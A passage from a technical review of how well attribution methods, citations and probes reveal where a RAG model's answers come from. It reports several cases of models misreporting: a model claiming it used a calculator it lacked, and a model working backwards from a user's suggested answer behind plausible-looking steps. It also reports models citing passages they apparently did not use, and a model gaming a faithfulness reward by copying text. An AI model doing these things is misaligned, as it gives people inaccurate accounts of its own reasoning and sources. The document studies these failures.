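where $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection on that prompt. Adding up all the edges that lead into a feature gives the total input that determines whether it becomes active.

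Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024. They asked it to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph also had a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two steps.

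Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers tested its predictions on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the intermediate step helped produce the answer. A comparable test for the doctor's question would be to find features for a percentage, suppress them and see whether the answer changed.

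The same method can test a chain of thought. Lindsey and colleagues found that when the model wrote out steps for the square root of 0.64, it did compute the square root of 64. It could not compute the cosine of 23,423, but in one case it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. In another case, the user suggested a final answer of 4, and the next step after the cosine was to multiply by 5. The model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5, and gave 0.8 as the cosine. Changing the user's suggestion consistently changed where the reasoning ended up. The written steps alone looked like an ordinary calculation. The problems were artificial, though, and the researchers already had a clear guess about what they would find.

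Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even in those cases the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### When the answer is in the prompt

Attribution graphs have a particular weakness with retrieved text. Because the method keeps attention patterns fixed, a graph can show that information moved from one place to another but not why. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", and Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph leads back to the letter of the correct option but doesn't show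 how the model identified that option as correct.

RAG often depends on this kind of lookup. If a prompt contains five sales figures from five company reports, a graph might trace the answer to the right figure but omit how the model selected it, which may be what a reader wants explained.

Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, nevertheless found useful patterns in graphs of RAG answers. They compared 500 correct answers with 500 incorrect ones in each of three sets of questions that require facts from several passages. Their main model was LLaMA-3 8B Instruct. They combined all the features at each token's position, rather than labeling them, and studied the overall shape of the graph.

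Correct answers tended to have longer paths from the prompt to the answer and more connections between tokens than incorrect ones, where more of the information passed through a few central tokens. The model also made more use of its middle layers when it was right and its early layers when it was wrong. Guo and colleagues think the model may be matching surface patterns in the retrieved text when it answers incorrectly. A second model, Qwen-3 8B, showed similar differences. However, some of the contrast may come from the questions, since the ones a model gets wrong are probably harder on average.

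Guo and colleagues also tested prompts that mixed helpful passages with distracting ones. In many of the failures, the question lost influence as the model generated the answer, and the retrieved text came to dominate. A passage can therefore have a large effect on an answer because the question has too little. Someone who sees only a high attribution score could mistake this for good use of evidence.

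The shape of a graph can also indicate that an answer is probably wrong, but it doesn't identify the mistake. Guo and colleagues used graph shape to build an error detector, and *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) uses a similar one to predict whether single reasoning steps are correct. Because Guo and colleagues combined the features at each position, their graphs can show that passage B affected the dose through a short path, but not that the model subtracted 20 mg.

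### Who could use an internal explanation

Internal methods require the model's weights, so the customers of a company that keeps its weights secret can't apply them. Qi and colleagues accept this limitation in exchange for an accurate account of how a model uses its context. The company could run the analysis itself, but its customers would have to trust the result.

Attribution graphs also take a lot of work to produce and read. The replacement must be trained first, and for Claude 3.5 Haiku it had up to 30 million features. It can then be used for many prompts, but every graph still takes time and skill to read. Even after a program has removed the less important parts, a graph often has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of edges. Researchers can also mislabel features. Ameisen and colleagues did so even with addition, where they could check every feature against the full range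 of problems.

The replacement may also work differently from the model it imitates, even when their outputs match. Experiments like the one with California can reveal some of these differences. In such experiments, Ameisen and colleagues could predict the effects of a change fairly well a few layers later but much less well many layers later.

The doctor could not use a graph like this herself. An expert could summarize it as "the model subtracted 20 mg", which is as readable as a chain of thought and better supported. But she would have to trust the expert, and the summary would leave out most of the graph. This practical problem doesn't make the chain of thought any more faithful, but it does mean that most readers will accept an internal explanation on trust, as they do citations they never look up.

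An easier way to check for a suspected mistake, without the weights or the model's own explanation, is to change the usual dose in passage A from 100 mg to 40 mg and ask the question again. An answer of 32 mg would suggest that the model reduces the dose by 20%, and an answer of 20 mg would suggest that it subtracts 20 mg. Removing passages, as leave-one-out and SHAP do, would not distinguish between these two calculations. The person running the test has to think of the possible mistake first, which is easy with two passages and one calculation but much harder with an overall judgment based on forty studies.

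## Do models use the passages they cite?

Changing the dose in a passage shows whether a model's answer depends on the passage's content. Researchers have also left the cited passage unchanged, copied a few words of the answer into a passage that doesn't support it, and checked whether the model cited that passage instead.

### The planting test

Wallat and colleagues ran this test on Command R+ with questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real user questions that Wikipedia pages answer. It has four steps:

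1. The model answers a question from five passages and attaches citations to short phrases in its answer.
2. The researchers take one cited phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", and add it to a different passage. The phrases averaged two to four tokens.
3. The model answers the question again with the doctored passage in its prompt.
4. The researchers check whether the phrase reappears in the new answer and whether it now cites the doctored passage.

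If the original citation was faithful, adding a stray phrase to another passage should not affect it. The result depended heavily on which passage contained the phrase.

| Passage that received the phrase | Questions tested | Model cited the doctored passage |
|---|---|---|
| A random passage | 1,344 | 12% |
| A passage the model had judged relevant but not cited | 702 | 57% |
| A passage the model had cited for something else | 829 | 55% |

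These percentages leave out the 30 to 37 percent of reruns in which the phrase did not reappear. For random passages, the model cited the doctored passage in 116 of the remaining 936 cases.

The 12 percent is the easiest figure to interpret because a random passage has nothing to do with the question, but a relevant passage may already contain part of the evidence. If it describes the world's tallest penguin without naming the species, adding "Emperor penguin" makes it a fairly reasonable source to cite.

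The published version of *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) summarizes its result as "up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness". That figure is the highest of three rates at which the model cited a doctored passage, not the share of unfaithful citations in ordinary answers.

### A control without the planted words

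Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model about one-fifteenth the size of Command R+. In one case, they asked who plays the Joker in the Batman film *The Dark Knight*. The model answered "Heath Ledger" and cited passage 1, an article about him. Passage 4 summarized an episode of a Batman cartoon and mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. When Khan and Bhuyan added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of passage 4, the model gave the same answer but cited passage 4, even though the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

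A model might cite a doctored passage for reasons unrelated to the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore compared each rate with the rate in a control prompt without those words:

$$\text{Effect} = P(\text{cites the passage} \mid \text{words planted}) - P(\text{cites the passage} \mid \text{no words planted}).$$

For relevant passages that the model hadn't cited, the control rate is zero by construction. Removing the planted words restores the original prompt, and the model always chose its most likely next token, so it gives the same answer with the same citations. Random passages needed new runs because swapping in a passage from another question changes the prompt even without the planted words. Across all the models tested, the random passage was cited without the planted words in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

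The control mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for a different sentence. The model cited the doctored passage somewhere in its answer in 79 to 90 percent of cases, depending on the dataset. That rate alone is not evidence of unfaithful citation, because the researchers had selected passages that the answer already cited, so the control rate was 100 percent. Planting the words made such citations 10 to 21 percentage points less common. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations on the sentence that the planted words came from, planting the words increased citations by 10.6 to 19.7 points, though only one of the four datasets had enough questions for a reliable estimate.

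The table gives the effect for the other two kinds of passage, counting only citations on the matching sentence.

| Dataset | Relevant but uncited passage | Random passage |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 points | 10.8 points |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 points | 4.4 points |
| HAGRID | 14.8 points | 7.6 points |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 points | 2.1 points |

The first three datasets use Wikipedia. RAGTruth uses other web pages and has longer answers, and Khan and Bhuyan can't tell which difference explains its low rate. The rates vary enough between datasets that a rate from one shouldn't be treated as the model's general rate.

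### Why 57 percent and 14 percent aren't comparable

Both studies used Natural Questions, but the rate for relevant, uncited passages was 57 percent in one and 14 percent in the other. The studies differed in much more than the model, so these rates don't show that Qwen is four times as faithful as Command R+.

Command R+ marks the exact words that each citation covers, so Wallat and colleagues could plant those words, which were often the name at the center of the claim. Qwen doesn't mark them, so Khan and Bhuyan planted the four consecutive words with the most letters, which may leave out the important part of the claim.

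The studies also differed in how many citations a model could give. Command R+ can cite several passages for one phrase, and in one of Wallat and colleagues' examples it cites three for the title of a novel. It could therefore have cited the doctored passage alongside the original. Khan and Bhuyan's prompt required exactly one citation per sentence, so a model could cite a doctored passage only in place of the original.

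Finally, Wallat and colleagues excluded reruns in which the phrase didn't reappear, while Khan and Bhuyan counted every case. Counting the excluded reruns as cases in which the citation didn't move would lower the 57 percent to between 36 and 40 percent. The exclusions therefore explain some of the gap, but probably less than half.

The two studies found similar figures for random passages, 12 percent and 10.8 percent. This may be a coincidence, but it would make sense if Command R+ tends to add an extra citation when the doctored passage is on topic.

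### What a moved citation shows

In the Heath Ledger case, the answer stayed the same and the better source was still available, but the citation moved because four words had appeared elsewhere. This is good evidence that surface wording can determine where a model puts a citation.

Khan and Bhuyan go further and write that the model cited "a source it did not use during inference". The test can't establish this, because the second answer came from a new run with the planted words in the prompt, and the model may have copied from them. The doctored passage also came close to stating the claim, since it described the Joker's exploits and ended with "Heath Ledger plays the". The prompt told the model to answer only from the passages, so citing a passage that contained the words could count as following instructions. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this reading but haven't checked by hand how often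 it applies. They always planted the words at the end of a passage, so the words' position may explain part of the effect.

A moved citation also doesn't show that the answer came from memory. The model might have taken Ledger's name from the article and then placed the citation by looking for matching words. In that case, the answer came from a retrieved passage, but the citation pointed to the wrong one.

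A citation that stays where it was isn't necessarily faithful, either. A model could answer from memory, compare its answer carefully with all five passages and cite the one that supports it best. It would pass the planting test every time, even though none of its citations would show where its answers came from. The 14 percent figure could therefore be higher or lower than the true share of unfaithful citations.

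Evidence from inside a model also suggests that citations depend on wording. Van Dort and Heuss ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs of prompts that asked the same question, one with a passage that answered it and one with an irrelevant passage. They then copied some of the model's internal values from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching. In an example about the capital of Uganda, copying the values at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or remove the citation. The values at the answer, "Kampala", mattered less than Van Dort and Heuss had expected they would if the model based its citation on how it had found the answer.

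They also multiplied the outputs of the parts of the model that promoted citing by 1.2. This made more than 90 percent of missing citations appear, with almost no effect on whether the answers were right. But on questions that required several documents, the same kind of adjustment also raised the share of correct answers from 55 to 64 percent, so citing and answering aren't completely separate.

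### Changing the fact instead of the wording

To test directly whether an answer came from a passage, researchers have to change what the passage states. Abbas and colleagues altered dates and other numbers in passages, and counted an answer as coming from memory if it kept the original value. Across six models, between 1.2 and 15.7 percent of the answers that could be classified came from memory by this measure. In the four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters, 89 to 100 percent of these answers still included a citation, compared with 93 to 98 percent of the answers that followed the altered passages. The presence of a citation was therefore almost no help in judging whether an answer came from memory.

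The method is easy to get wrong. Abbas and colleagues at first altered the passages but not their titles, so a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could contain the date 2029. A model that answered "2016" might have read it in the title, but its answer counted as coming from memory. Correcting this roughly halved the measured rates of answering from memory.

The size of the change also matters. Qwen2.5-7B kept the original date in 4.6 percent of answers when the false one was two to five years away, compared with 16.3 percent when it was 120 to 200 years away. A model may answer from memory when a passage is absurd, even if it would have relied on the unaltered version. In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model, with 14 billion parameters, gave the date from the passage but added the date from its memory and a note that the source seemed wrong.

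Abbas and colleagues also found that an automatic entailment checker couldn't tell which answers came from memory. They attribute this to models choosing citations that agree with their answers. That is a good explanation for ordinary prompts, but in this test no passage contained the original value. All 35 of Qwen2.5-7B's answers from memory cited a passage that lacked that value, yet the checker rated them as better supported on average than the rest. The checker seems to have missed a plain contradiction, at least in this test.

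Abbas and colleagues made the same change in every passage, so their test can tell whether an answer came from memory or from the retrieved text, but not which passage the model used. A fuller test could put a different value in each passage. If passage 1 named one actor as the Joker and passage 4 named another, an experimenter could tell from the answer which passage the model used and check whether the model cited it. The disagreement between passages might itself change how the model answers, so the test should include some questions on which only one passage has the relevant fact.

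A test of whether a model uses the passages it cites would also need a control for chance if the model samples its tokens. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes a suitable design for a forecasting model that reads news articles. The researchers remove one article at a time, and they also rerun the 354 original prompts to separate the effect of a missing article from the ordinary variation between runs.

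Command R+, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 all date from 2024, so these results may not hold for current systems. Within the Qwen family, larger models kept the original value more often, but the largest one tested had only 14 billion parameters. Planting words and altering facts both need only a model's text output, so outside researchers could run either test on a current commercial model if they can supply the passages.

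### Training for correct answers doesn't fix citations

Developers trained search agents such as Search-R1 and ReSearch by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers. Such training might also improve citations, since a model that makes better use of its sources should be better at citing the one it used. Khan and Bhuyan tested this with three existing agents trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They gave each agent the same five passages as the original model and planted words in relevant, uncited ones. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between how often each agent's citations moved and how often the original model's did. A negative number means that the agent's citations moved less often.

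| Dataset | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | −1.2 | +0.1 | +0.7 |
| QAMPARI | +4.3 | −1.6 | +3.1 |
| HAGRID | −0.9 | −1.2 | +3.8 |
| RAGTruth | +1.3 | +0.8 | +3.0 |

None of the agents was clearly better than the original model. The only statistically significant difference was R-Search's increase on RAGTruth, and it was not significant when Khan and Bhuyan used random passages instead.

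The study had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about seven points, which rules out a large improvement. But seven points is half of the original rate on Natural Questions, so training could have prevented a quarter of the moved citations there without the study detecting it. The RAGTruth estimates are more precise and allow an improvement of less than one point.

The result is unsurprising. An agent that finds the right answer but attaches the wrong citation loses no reward, so training does not push it to change how it cites. But the agents had learned to search several times before answering, and the test had them answer from five passages they had not chosen. They might cite differently when they run their own searches. Search-R1 also declined to answer 52 percent of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37 percent for the original model. If it tended to skip questions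 that were hard to cite, its rate would look better than it should.

### Rewarding better citations

*DR Tulu* (2025) describes another approach, which rewards a research agent directly for its citations. A language model extracts the claims from an answer and judges whether the cited text supports each one, giving 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. The agent also gets credit for citing sources that exist in its records. This should reduce invented and irrelevant citations, but the agent can still get full marks by answering from memory and then adding a citation that supports the answer.

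Rewarding a model for answers that the passages support can also make its answers less accurate. In *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B to write answers that an automatic checker would judge faithful to the passages. The model reached 98.9 out of 100 on this reward, largely by copying sentences and writing less. Its answers shrank from 74 words to 14, and its accuracy score fell from 45.5 to 27.6. Common remedies replaced one shortcut with another. The paper proposes scoring each sentence separately, so that a copied or empty sentence loses credit even when the rest of the answer is good.

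Chuang and colleagues' reward comes closer to measuring whether a model uses the passages it cites, because it depends on the effect of removing the cited sentences. But without their correction for length, the model learned to cite far more text, and its citation score on HotpotQA fell below its starting value. They also didn't test whether the improved citations would still point to the same sentences if someone planted words elsewhere.

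*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) trains models to report when outside information, such as another AI's answer, influenced them. The training examples come from comparing each model's answers under different conditions, so the labels reflect actual influence. The researchers also tried a version with reinforcement learning, which failed. When the information had changed the model's answer, the model acknowledged the influence only 2 to 5 percent of the time, about as often as before training. The information had no influence in about 79 percent of the runs, so a model could earn most of the reward by never acknowledging any. The researchers had not balanced the examples with and without influence, and doing so might have helped.

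Khan and Bhuyan suggest using the planting test in training and penalizing the model whenever its citation moves to the passage with the planted words. This would take little compute and wouldn't require a judge. But the model could avoid the penalty by learning to ignore passages that end in an odd fragment, or by writing answers from memory and then matching them to the passages more carefully.

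A reward based on altered facts would be harder to satisfy in this way, because the answer would have to change with the cited passage. It might also teach a model to accept any passage it is given, which is dangerous if someone has tampered with a source. A safer version would let the model keep a well-supported answer and penalize it only for citing a passage that contradicts that answer.

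## What attribution scores show when the model already knows the answer

Suppose a model gives the answer "Berlin" a probability of 0.9 whether or not its prompt contains the passage about Germany's capital. The passage's leave-one-out score is $\log(0.9/0.9)$, or 0. If adding the passage to any other set of passages makes no difference either, its Shapley value is also 0.

The score of zero could arise in two different ways. The model may have ignored the passage and answered from its weights, or it may have taken "Berlin" from the passage even though it would have given the same answer from memory.

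### When the passage and memory are each enough

Philosophers call an event causally overdetermined if it has several causes and each would have been enough alone. An example is a window hit at the same moment by two stones, each thrown hard enough to break it. If we blame a thrower only when the window would have stayed intact without their stone, we blame neither, although most people would blame both. If one stone arrives first, only that stone breaks the window, but by the same test we still don't blame its thrower, because the other stone would have broken the window anyway.

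A passage and a model's memory can be related in either way. Two duplicate passages cause similar trouble for leave-one-out, and Shapley values solve it by also counting prompts that contain neither. That solution doesn't work here because no prompt is without the model's memory. If someone could switch off what the model knows about Germany, the probabilities of "Berlin" might look like this:

| | Without the passage | With the passage |
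|---|---|---|
| Memory off | 0 | 0.9 |
| Memory on | 0.9 | 0.9 |

An ordinary Shapley calculation uses only the bottom row of the table, so it gives the passage a score of zero. Treating memory as another player would give memory and the passage 0.45 each. Even the full table would only show how well the model could answer from each source alone, not which one it used when it had both.

### Deleting a passage and editing it

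Deleting a passage tests whether the model can answer without it, and editing the passage to state a different answer tests whether the model changes its answer to match. The table lists the expected answers for four kinds of model.

| What the model does | Answer if the passage is missing | Answer if the passage names Bonn |
|---|---|---|
| Needs the passage | No reliable answer | Bonn |
| Uses the passage but also knows the answer | Berlin | Bonn |
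| Ignores the passage | Berlin | Berlin |
| Checks the passage against memory and trusts memory | Berlin | Berlin |

Deleting the passage can't distinguish the last three cases. Editing it can identify a model that uses the passage without needing it, but if the model still answers "Berlin" after the edit, it may have processed the edited passage but overridden it.

Abbas and colleagues checked whether deletion scores could identify the answers that their editing test had attributed to memory. They measured this with the AUC, the chance that a score correctly ranks a random answer from memory against a random answer from the passages. Guessing gives 0.5. Leave-one-out reached 0.541 to 0.667 on six models, and ContextCite reached 0.507 on the one model tested. They suggest that deleting a passage removes support for every possible answer, whereas an edit forces the model to choose between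 two.

Comparing the model's predictions at the disputed word with and without all the passages worked better, with an average AUC of 0.79. But this comparison mostly detects prior knowledge. When Qwen2.5-7B could produce a value unaided, 13.2 percent of its answers came from memory, compared with 2.9 percent when it couldn't. Among the values it knew, the AUC fell to 0.651. Abbas and colleagues conclude that the comparison isn't accurate enough to act on, because false alarms outnumbered correct warnings.

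What deletion shows also depends on the instructions and on what remains in the prompt. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model without any passages correctly answered 83.7 percent of questions about well-known people and things. When the prompt contained three true but irrelevant passages and an instruction to answer only from the context, the model declined to answer in all 147 runs. The two conditions aren't perfectly matched, because a model without passages needs a different instruction.

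Under such an instruction, replacing the Berlin passage with an irrelevant one could lower the probability of "Berlin" from 0.9 to almost zero, even though the model knows the answer. The passage would get a high score because the instruction allows the model to answer when the passage is present, not because the passage adds new information. Ordinary leave-one-out can have the same effect because it keeps the instruction and the other passages. Even without such an instruction, irrelevant text can keep a model from giving an answer it knows. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites earlier work in which six models disregarded their trained answer in more than 60 percent of cases when an unrelated passage came before the question.

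Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, object that editing the prompt confuses where an answer comes from with how a model settles a conflict between the prompt and what it already knows. The edit creates a conflict that the original prompt didn't contain, and the model may handle the two situations differently.

Changing a passage can also affect a model's performance even when the correct answer stays the same. In *MemoReason* (2026), replacing only the names in a set of documents lowered the accuracy of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct from 58.3 to 54.5 percent, while replacing only the numbers and dates made no clear difference. A careful editing test therefore needs a control edit that changes something other than the answer.

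### Teaching a model the facts first

Researchers can only estimate what an ordinary model knows. Trinh and colleagues controlled this by fine-tuning three models (training them further) on cybersecurity documents. Without any context, LLaMA3-8B's accuracy on multiple-choice cybersecurity questions rose from 42.2 to 76.6 percent, and Qwen3-8B's from 53.8 to 96.8 percent.

The benchmark, WMDP-Cyber++, has 1,987 questions, each with a context of six segments. Three segments come from the training documents, so the fine-tuned model has already seen their content, and three come from documents left out of the training. Trinh and colleagues tested ContextCite, AttriBoT, TokenShapley and TracLLM. TracLLM repeatedly splits the context in half and keeps the parts that seem to matter most.

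For each question, they compared how a method ranked the six segments before and after fine-tuning. Their measure was rank-biased overlap:

$$\text{RBO} = (1-\rho)\sum_{d \geq 1} \rho^{\,d-1} A_d.$$

Here $A_d$ is the share of the top $d$ segments that the two rankings have in common. With $\rho = 0.5$, agreement on the top segment has a weight of one half, agreement on the top two a quarter, and so on. Identical rankings score 1.

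Agreement ranged from 0.34 to 0.56, depending on the method and model. Two random orderings of six segments would score about 0.32 on average by the same formula, so the lowest results were barely better than chance. Some of the disagreement may not come from the new knowledge, since fine-tuning can change a model in other ways and some attribution methods use random samples. Running each method twice on the same model would show how much the rankings vary from sampling alone.

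Scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM generally fell after fine-tuning. TokenShapley's scores barely changed, probably because it compares the model's internal representations of words and doesn't measure how likely the answer is.

Trinh and colleagues also measured how well each method found the evidence that a model needed before fine-tuning. They compared the model's accuracy in four conditions: with no context, with the full context, with only the top-ranked segments, and with everything except those segments. If $\text{Acc}$ is the accuracy in each condition, then

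$$\text{Utility} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{top only}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{none}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{full}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{none}}}, \qquad \text{Impact} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{full}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{top removed}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{full}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{none}}}.$$

Suppose accuracy is 40 percent with no context and 80 percent with the full context. If the top segment alone gives 60 percent and the other five together give 70 percent, the utility is 0.5 and the impact is 0.25. The final score is the square root of their product, about 0.35. TracLLM had the best score in seven of nine settings, but its rankings were among the least stable after fine-tuning.

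### Telling known segments from new ones

Trinh and colleagues then adapted the methods to label each segment as known or new. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, they counted a segment as new if it received an above-average share of the credit. For ContextCite and TracLLM, they compared each segment's score with how well the model could produce the answer without context. Half the segments were new, so guessing would be right half the time. The best result was 0.52, and changing the cutoff wouldn't have helped, since the AUC was also close to 0.5.

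For the labelling test, Trinh and colleagues kept only questions that the fine-tuned model answered correctly without any context. The model needed none of the six segments, so removing a new segment might matter as little as removing a known one, which would help explain the near-chance labelling. That result shows that removal scores can't identify the source of an answer, but they may still measure the effects of removal well.

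ContextCite predicted those effects well on the three main question-answering and summarization datasets, where its linear datamodeling score ranged from 0.77 to 0.97. Trinh and colleagues point out that this test favors ContextCite, because it checks predictions about random removals and ContextCite fits its scores to random removals. The datasets didn't include the cybersecurity questions, so the high scores don't establish that ContextCite worked equally well on those questions.

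### Is a low score unfaithful?

Trinh and colleagues call the methods' attributions unfaithful when the model already has the knowledge in its weights. They distinguish the contribution of a segment's text from that of the knowledge it contains. In their view, a segment that supports a correct answer should score high, and its score shouldn't change if the model has also learned the same fact elsewhere.

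When a model already knows the answer, a passage that supports it may get a low attribution score. A system that discards low-scoring passages may then throw away the evidence a reader needs to check the answer. Chuang and colleagues' training reward has the same problem, because it is near zero for a correct citation that supports a well-known fact.

On a strict causal account, however, a passage should score zero if removing it changes nothing. The rankings should also change after fine-tuning, because the model has learned the content of three of the six segments and so depends on those segments less. A method that kept giving them high scores would also give a high score to a passage the model had ignored, which is the same mistake as a post-rationalized citation. If all that matters is whether a passage supports the answer, an entailment checker can determine that without examining the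 model.

The strict account also has a weakness, since it holds neither stone thrower responsible. If the model did take "Berlin" from the passage, a score of zero is misleading about how it got the answer, even though it correctly predicts the effect of deletion. Whether Trinh and colleagues are right to call a score unfaithful therefore depends on whether the model used the segment, which their benchmark doesn't test. They could test this by editing the known segments and checking whether the fine-tuned model's answers changed to match.

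When the model already knows the answer, attribution scores seem uninformative about the answer's source. Anyone who publishes the scores could make this clear by also reporting the answer's probability when the model is given no passages, which takes one more run. If that probability is already 0.9, low scores don't show that the model ignored its passages.

### Looking for the source inside the model

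Brink and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that predict something about a model from its internal values. To get examples where the source of the answer was known, they asked models to supply the name that completed a sentence about a Wikipedia passage. They first tested whether the model could recall the name without the passage. If it could, they removed the name from the passage, so the model had to use its memory. If it couldn't, they left the name in, so the model had to get it from the passage.

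One probe used the model's internal values $h_\ell$ at each layer $\ell$ as the model produced the first token of its answer. It combined them with learned weights $\alpha_\ell$ and calculated the probability that the answer came from memory:

$$p = \sigma\Big(w \cdot \sum_\ell \alpha_\ell h_\ell + b\Big).$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, and training determines $w$ and $b$. On new Wikipedia examples, this probe had an F1 score of about 0.92 out of 1 for each of three models with seven or eight billion parameters. Classifiers given only the text scored about 0.66, so the wording of the passages revealed part of the answer but not most of it.

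Brink and colleagues then tried the probe on questions that the model could answer either from memory or from the passage. It assigned 87.1 percent of the answers to the passage. They take this as evidence that the probe does more than detect whether the model knows the fact, and that models usually rely on the passage when either source would do.

But the probe may have partly learned to detect whether the name was in the prompt, rather than where the answer came from. In its training examples, the name was in the passage whenever the answer came from the passage, and never when it came from memory. Brink and colleagues tested this by giving models unrelated paragraphs that happened to contain the exact answer. The probe's score fell to 0.724, where 0.5 is chance. When both sources are available, the passage always contains the answer, so the 87.1 percent figure could be too high. Nobody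 knows the true source of those answers, so the figure can't be checked.

Editing passages gives a very similar result. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the three models Brink and colleagues studied, followed the altered passages for about 87 percent of the values it knew. The match may be a coincidence, since the questions differed. But the two methods have different weaknesses, and both suggest that models of this size usually use the passage even when they could answer without it. If so, a near-zero removal score for a well-known fact more often means that the model didn't need the passage than that it ignored it.

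Drawing on memory doesn't necessarily make citations worse, either, though that is the usual assumption. *FACTUM* (2026) separately measures how much a model's attention and its feed-forward layers (the MLPs, which researchers link to stored knowledge) contribute as it writes a citation. Strong feed-forward activity was associated with correct citations.

### Traces of earlier exposure

Another method looks for signs that the model saw a passage in training. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, call it Computational Reality Monitoring, after psychologists' term for how people tell things they perceived from things they imagined. They run the model with and without a passage and record its internal values at the last token. For layer $\ell$, they calculate

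$$\text{shift}_\ell = (h_\ell^{\text{with}} - h_\ell^{\text{without}}) \cdot v_\ell,$$

where $v_\ell$ is the direction in which these differences vary most. A classifier then uses the shifts from several layers to predict whether the passage was in the training data.

Across nine versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, the AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95. The best methods that used only the likelihood of the passage's text reached 0.55 to 0.60. Yu and colleagues treated Wikipedia text from before March 2017 as seen in training and text from after February 2018 as unseen, so the classifier might have been detecting differences between older and newer articles. Matching passages by topic changed the AUC little in the three models tested, but matched articles could still differ in age. On another benchmark, MIMIR, the method did no better than chance. Yu and colleagues attribute this to how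 MIMIR's seen and unseen passages were chosen.

Even a perfect test of whether a model saw a passage in training wouldn't identify the source of its answer. The model may take the answer from the passage in front of it even if it saw that passage in training, and it may know a fact from elsewhere when the passage is new. Yu and colleagues state that their method finds average differences between groups of passages and doesn't show which source the model used for any single answer. It could still help someone decide when to examine a low attribution score more closely.

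### Letting the model cite itself

A model could also state when it is using its own knowledge, as Wallat and colleagues propose. Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) developed a format for this, called RAEL, in *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation*. The model reviews the passages and then its own knowledge, writes a list of references, and answers. Each reference is either a quotation from the passages or a statement of the model's own knowledge with a confidence score.

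In one example, the model has to name the capital of the country where the Treaty on European Union was signed. A document states that it was signed in Maastricht, in the Netherlands. The model cites this document for the country and adds a reference of its own, "The capital of the Netherlands is Amsterdam", with a confidence of 0.8. Readers can see which part of the answer no document supports.

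Shen and colleagues also trained models to use the format. To set the confidence scores in the training data, they had the model write several documents from memory and counted the share that contained the right answer. After this training, Llama-3.1-8B's statements of its own knowledge supported the sentences that cited them 73 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the kind of question. But the researchers measured support with an entailment model, and Llama had written both the statements and the sentences, so the result doesn't show that Llama's memory produced the answer.

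The labels can also be false, because Shen and colleagues found that models sometimes rewrote a retrieved passage and presented it as their own knowledge. They looked for this on questions the model couldn't answer by itself. If a reference labeled as internal contained the answer, it had probably come from a passage. The rate ranged from 5.4 to 15.4 percent, depending on the model and method. Training reduced it from 14.3 to 5.4 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 11.1 to 10.5 percent for the 70-billion-parameter version.

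This check can't be used when the model already knows the answer given in the passage. Shen and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B tended to cite passages both when it knew nothing about a question and when it knew the answer well. So for a fact like Germany's capital, it would probably cite the passage whether it had used the passage or its own knowledge. Editing the passage could test whether the model labels its source correctly. If it labels "Berlin" as its own knowledge, changing the passage to name Bonn shouldn't change the answer.

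## Where SHAP fails for generated text

Shapley values can mislead even when a model needs the passages to answer. Shapley's four conditions assume a payoff function that gives each set of passages one fixed number, but a model that generates text doesn't provide such a function. It may write a different answer each time it runs on the same passages, and whoever computes the values has to decide how to score the answer and how to write the prompt when a passage is removed. Even with a sound payoff function, a Shapley value is an average, and people often draw conclusions from it that an average can't support.

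### Different answers to the same prompt

Most systems sample each token from the model's probabilities, so the same passages can lead to different answers and different payoffs. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) examines which of Shapley's conditions still hold under this randomness for four methods. It omits linearity because it never combines payoffs.

| Method | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player |
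|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, with a new answer every time a set comes up | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley values, with one stored answer for each set | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley values within a sliding window | No | No | Yes |
| Leave-one-out | No | Yes | Yes |

Two passages are enough to show why new answers break efficiency. Their scores are

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}[v(A) - v(\emptyset)] + \tfrac{1}{2}[v(AB) - v(B)], \qquad \phi_B = \tfrac{1}{2}[v(B) - v(\emptyset)] + \tfrac{1}{2}[v(AB) - v(A)].$$

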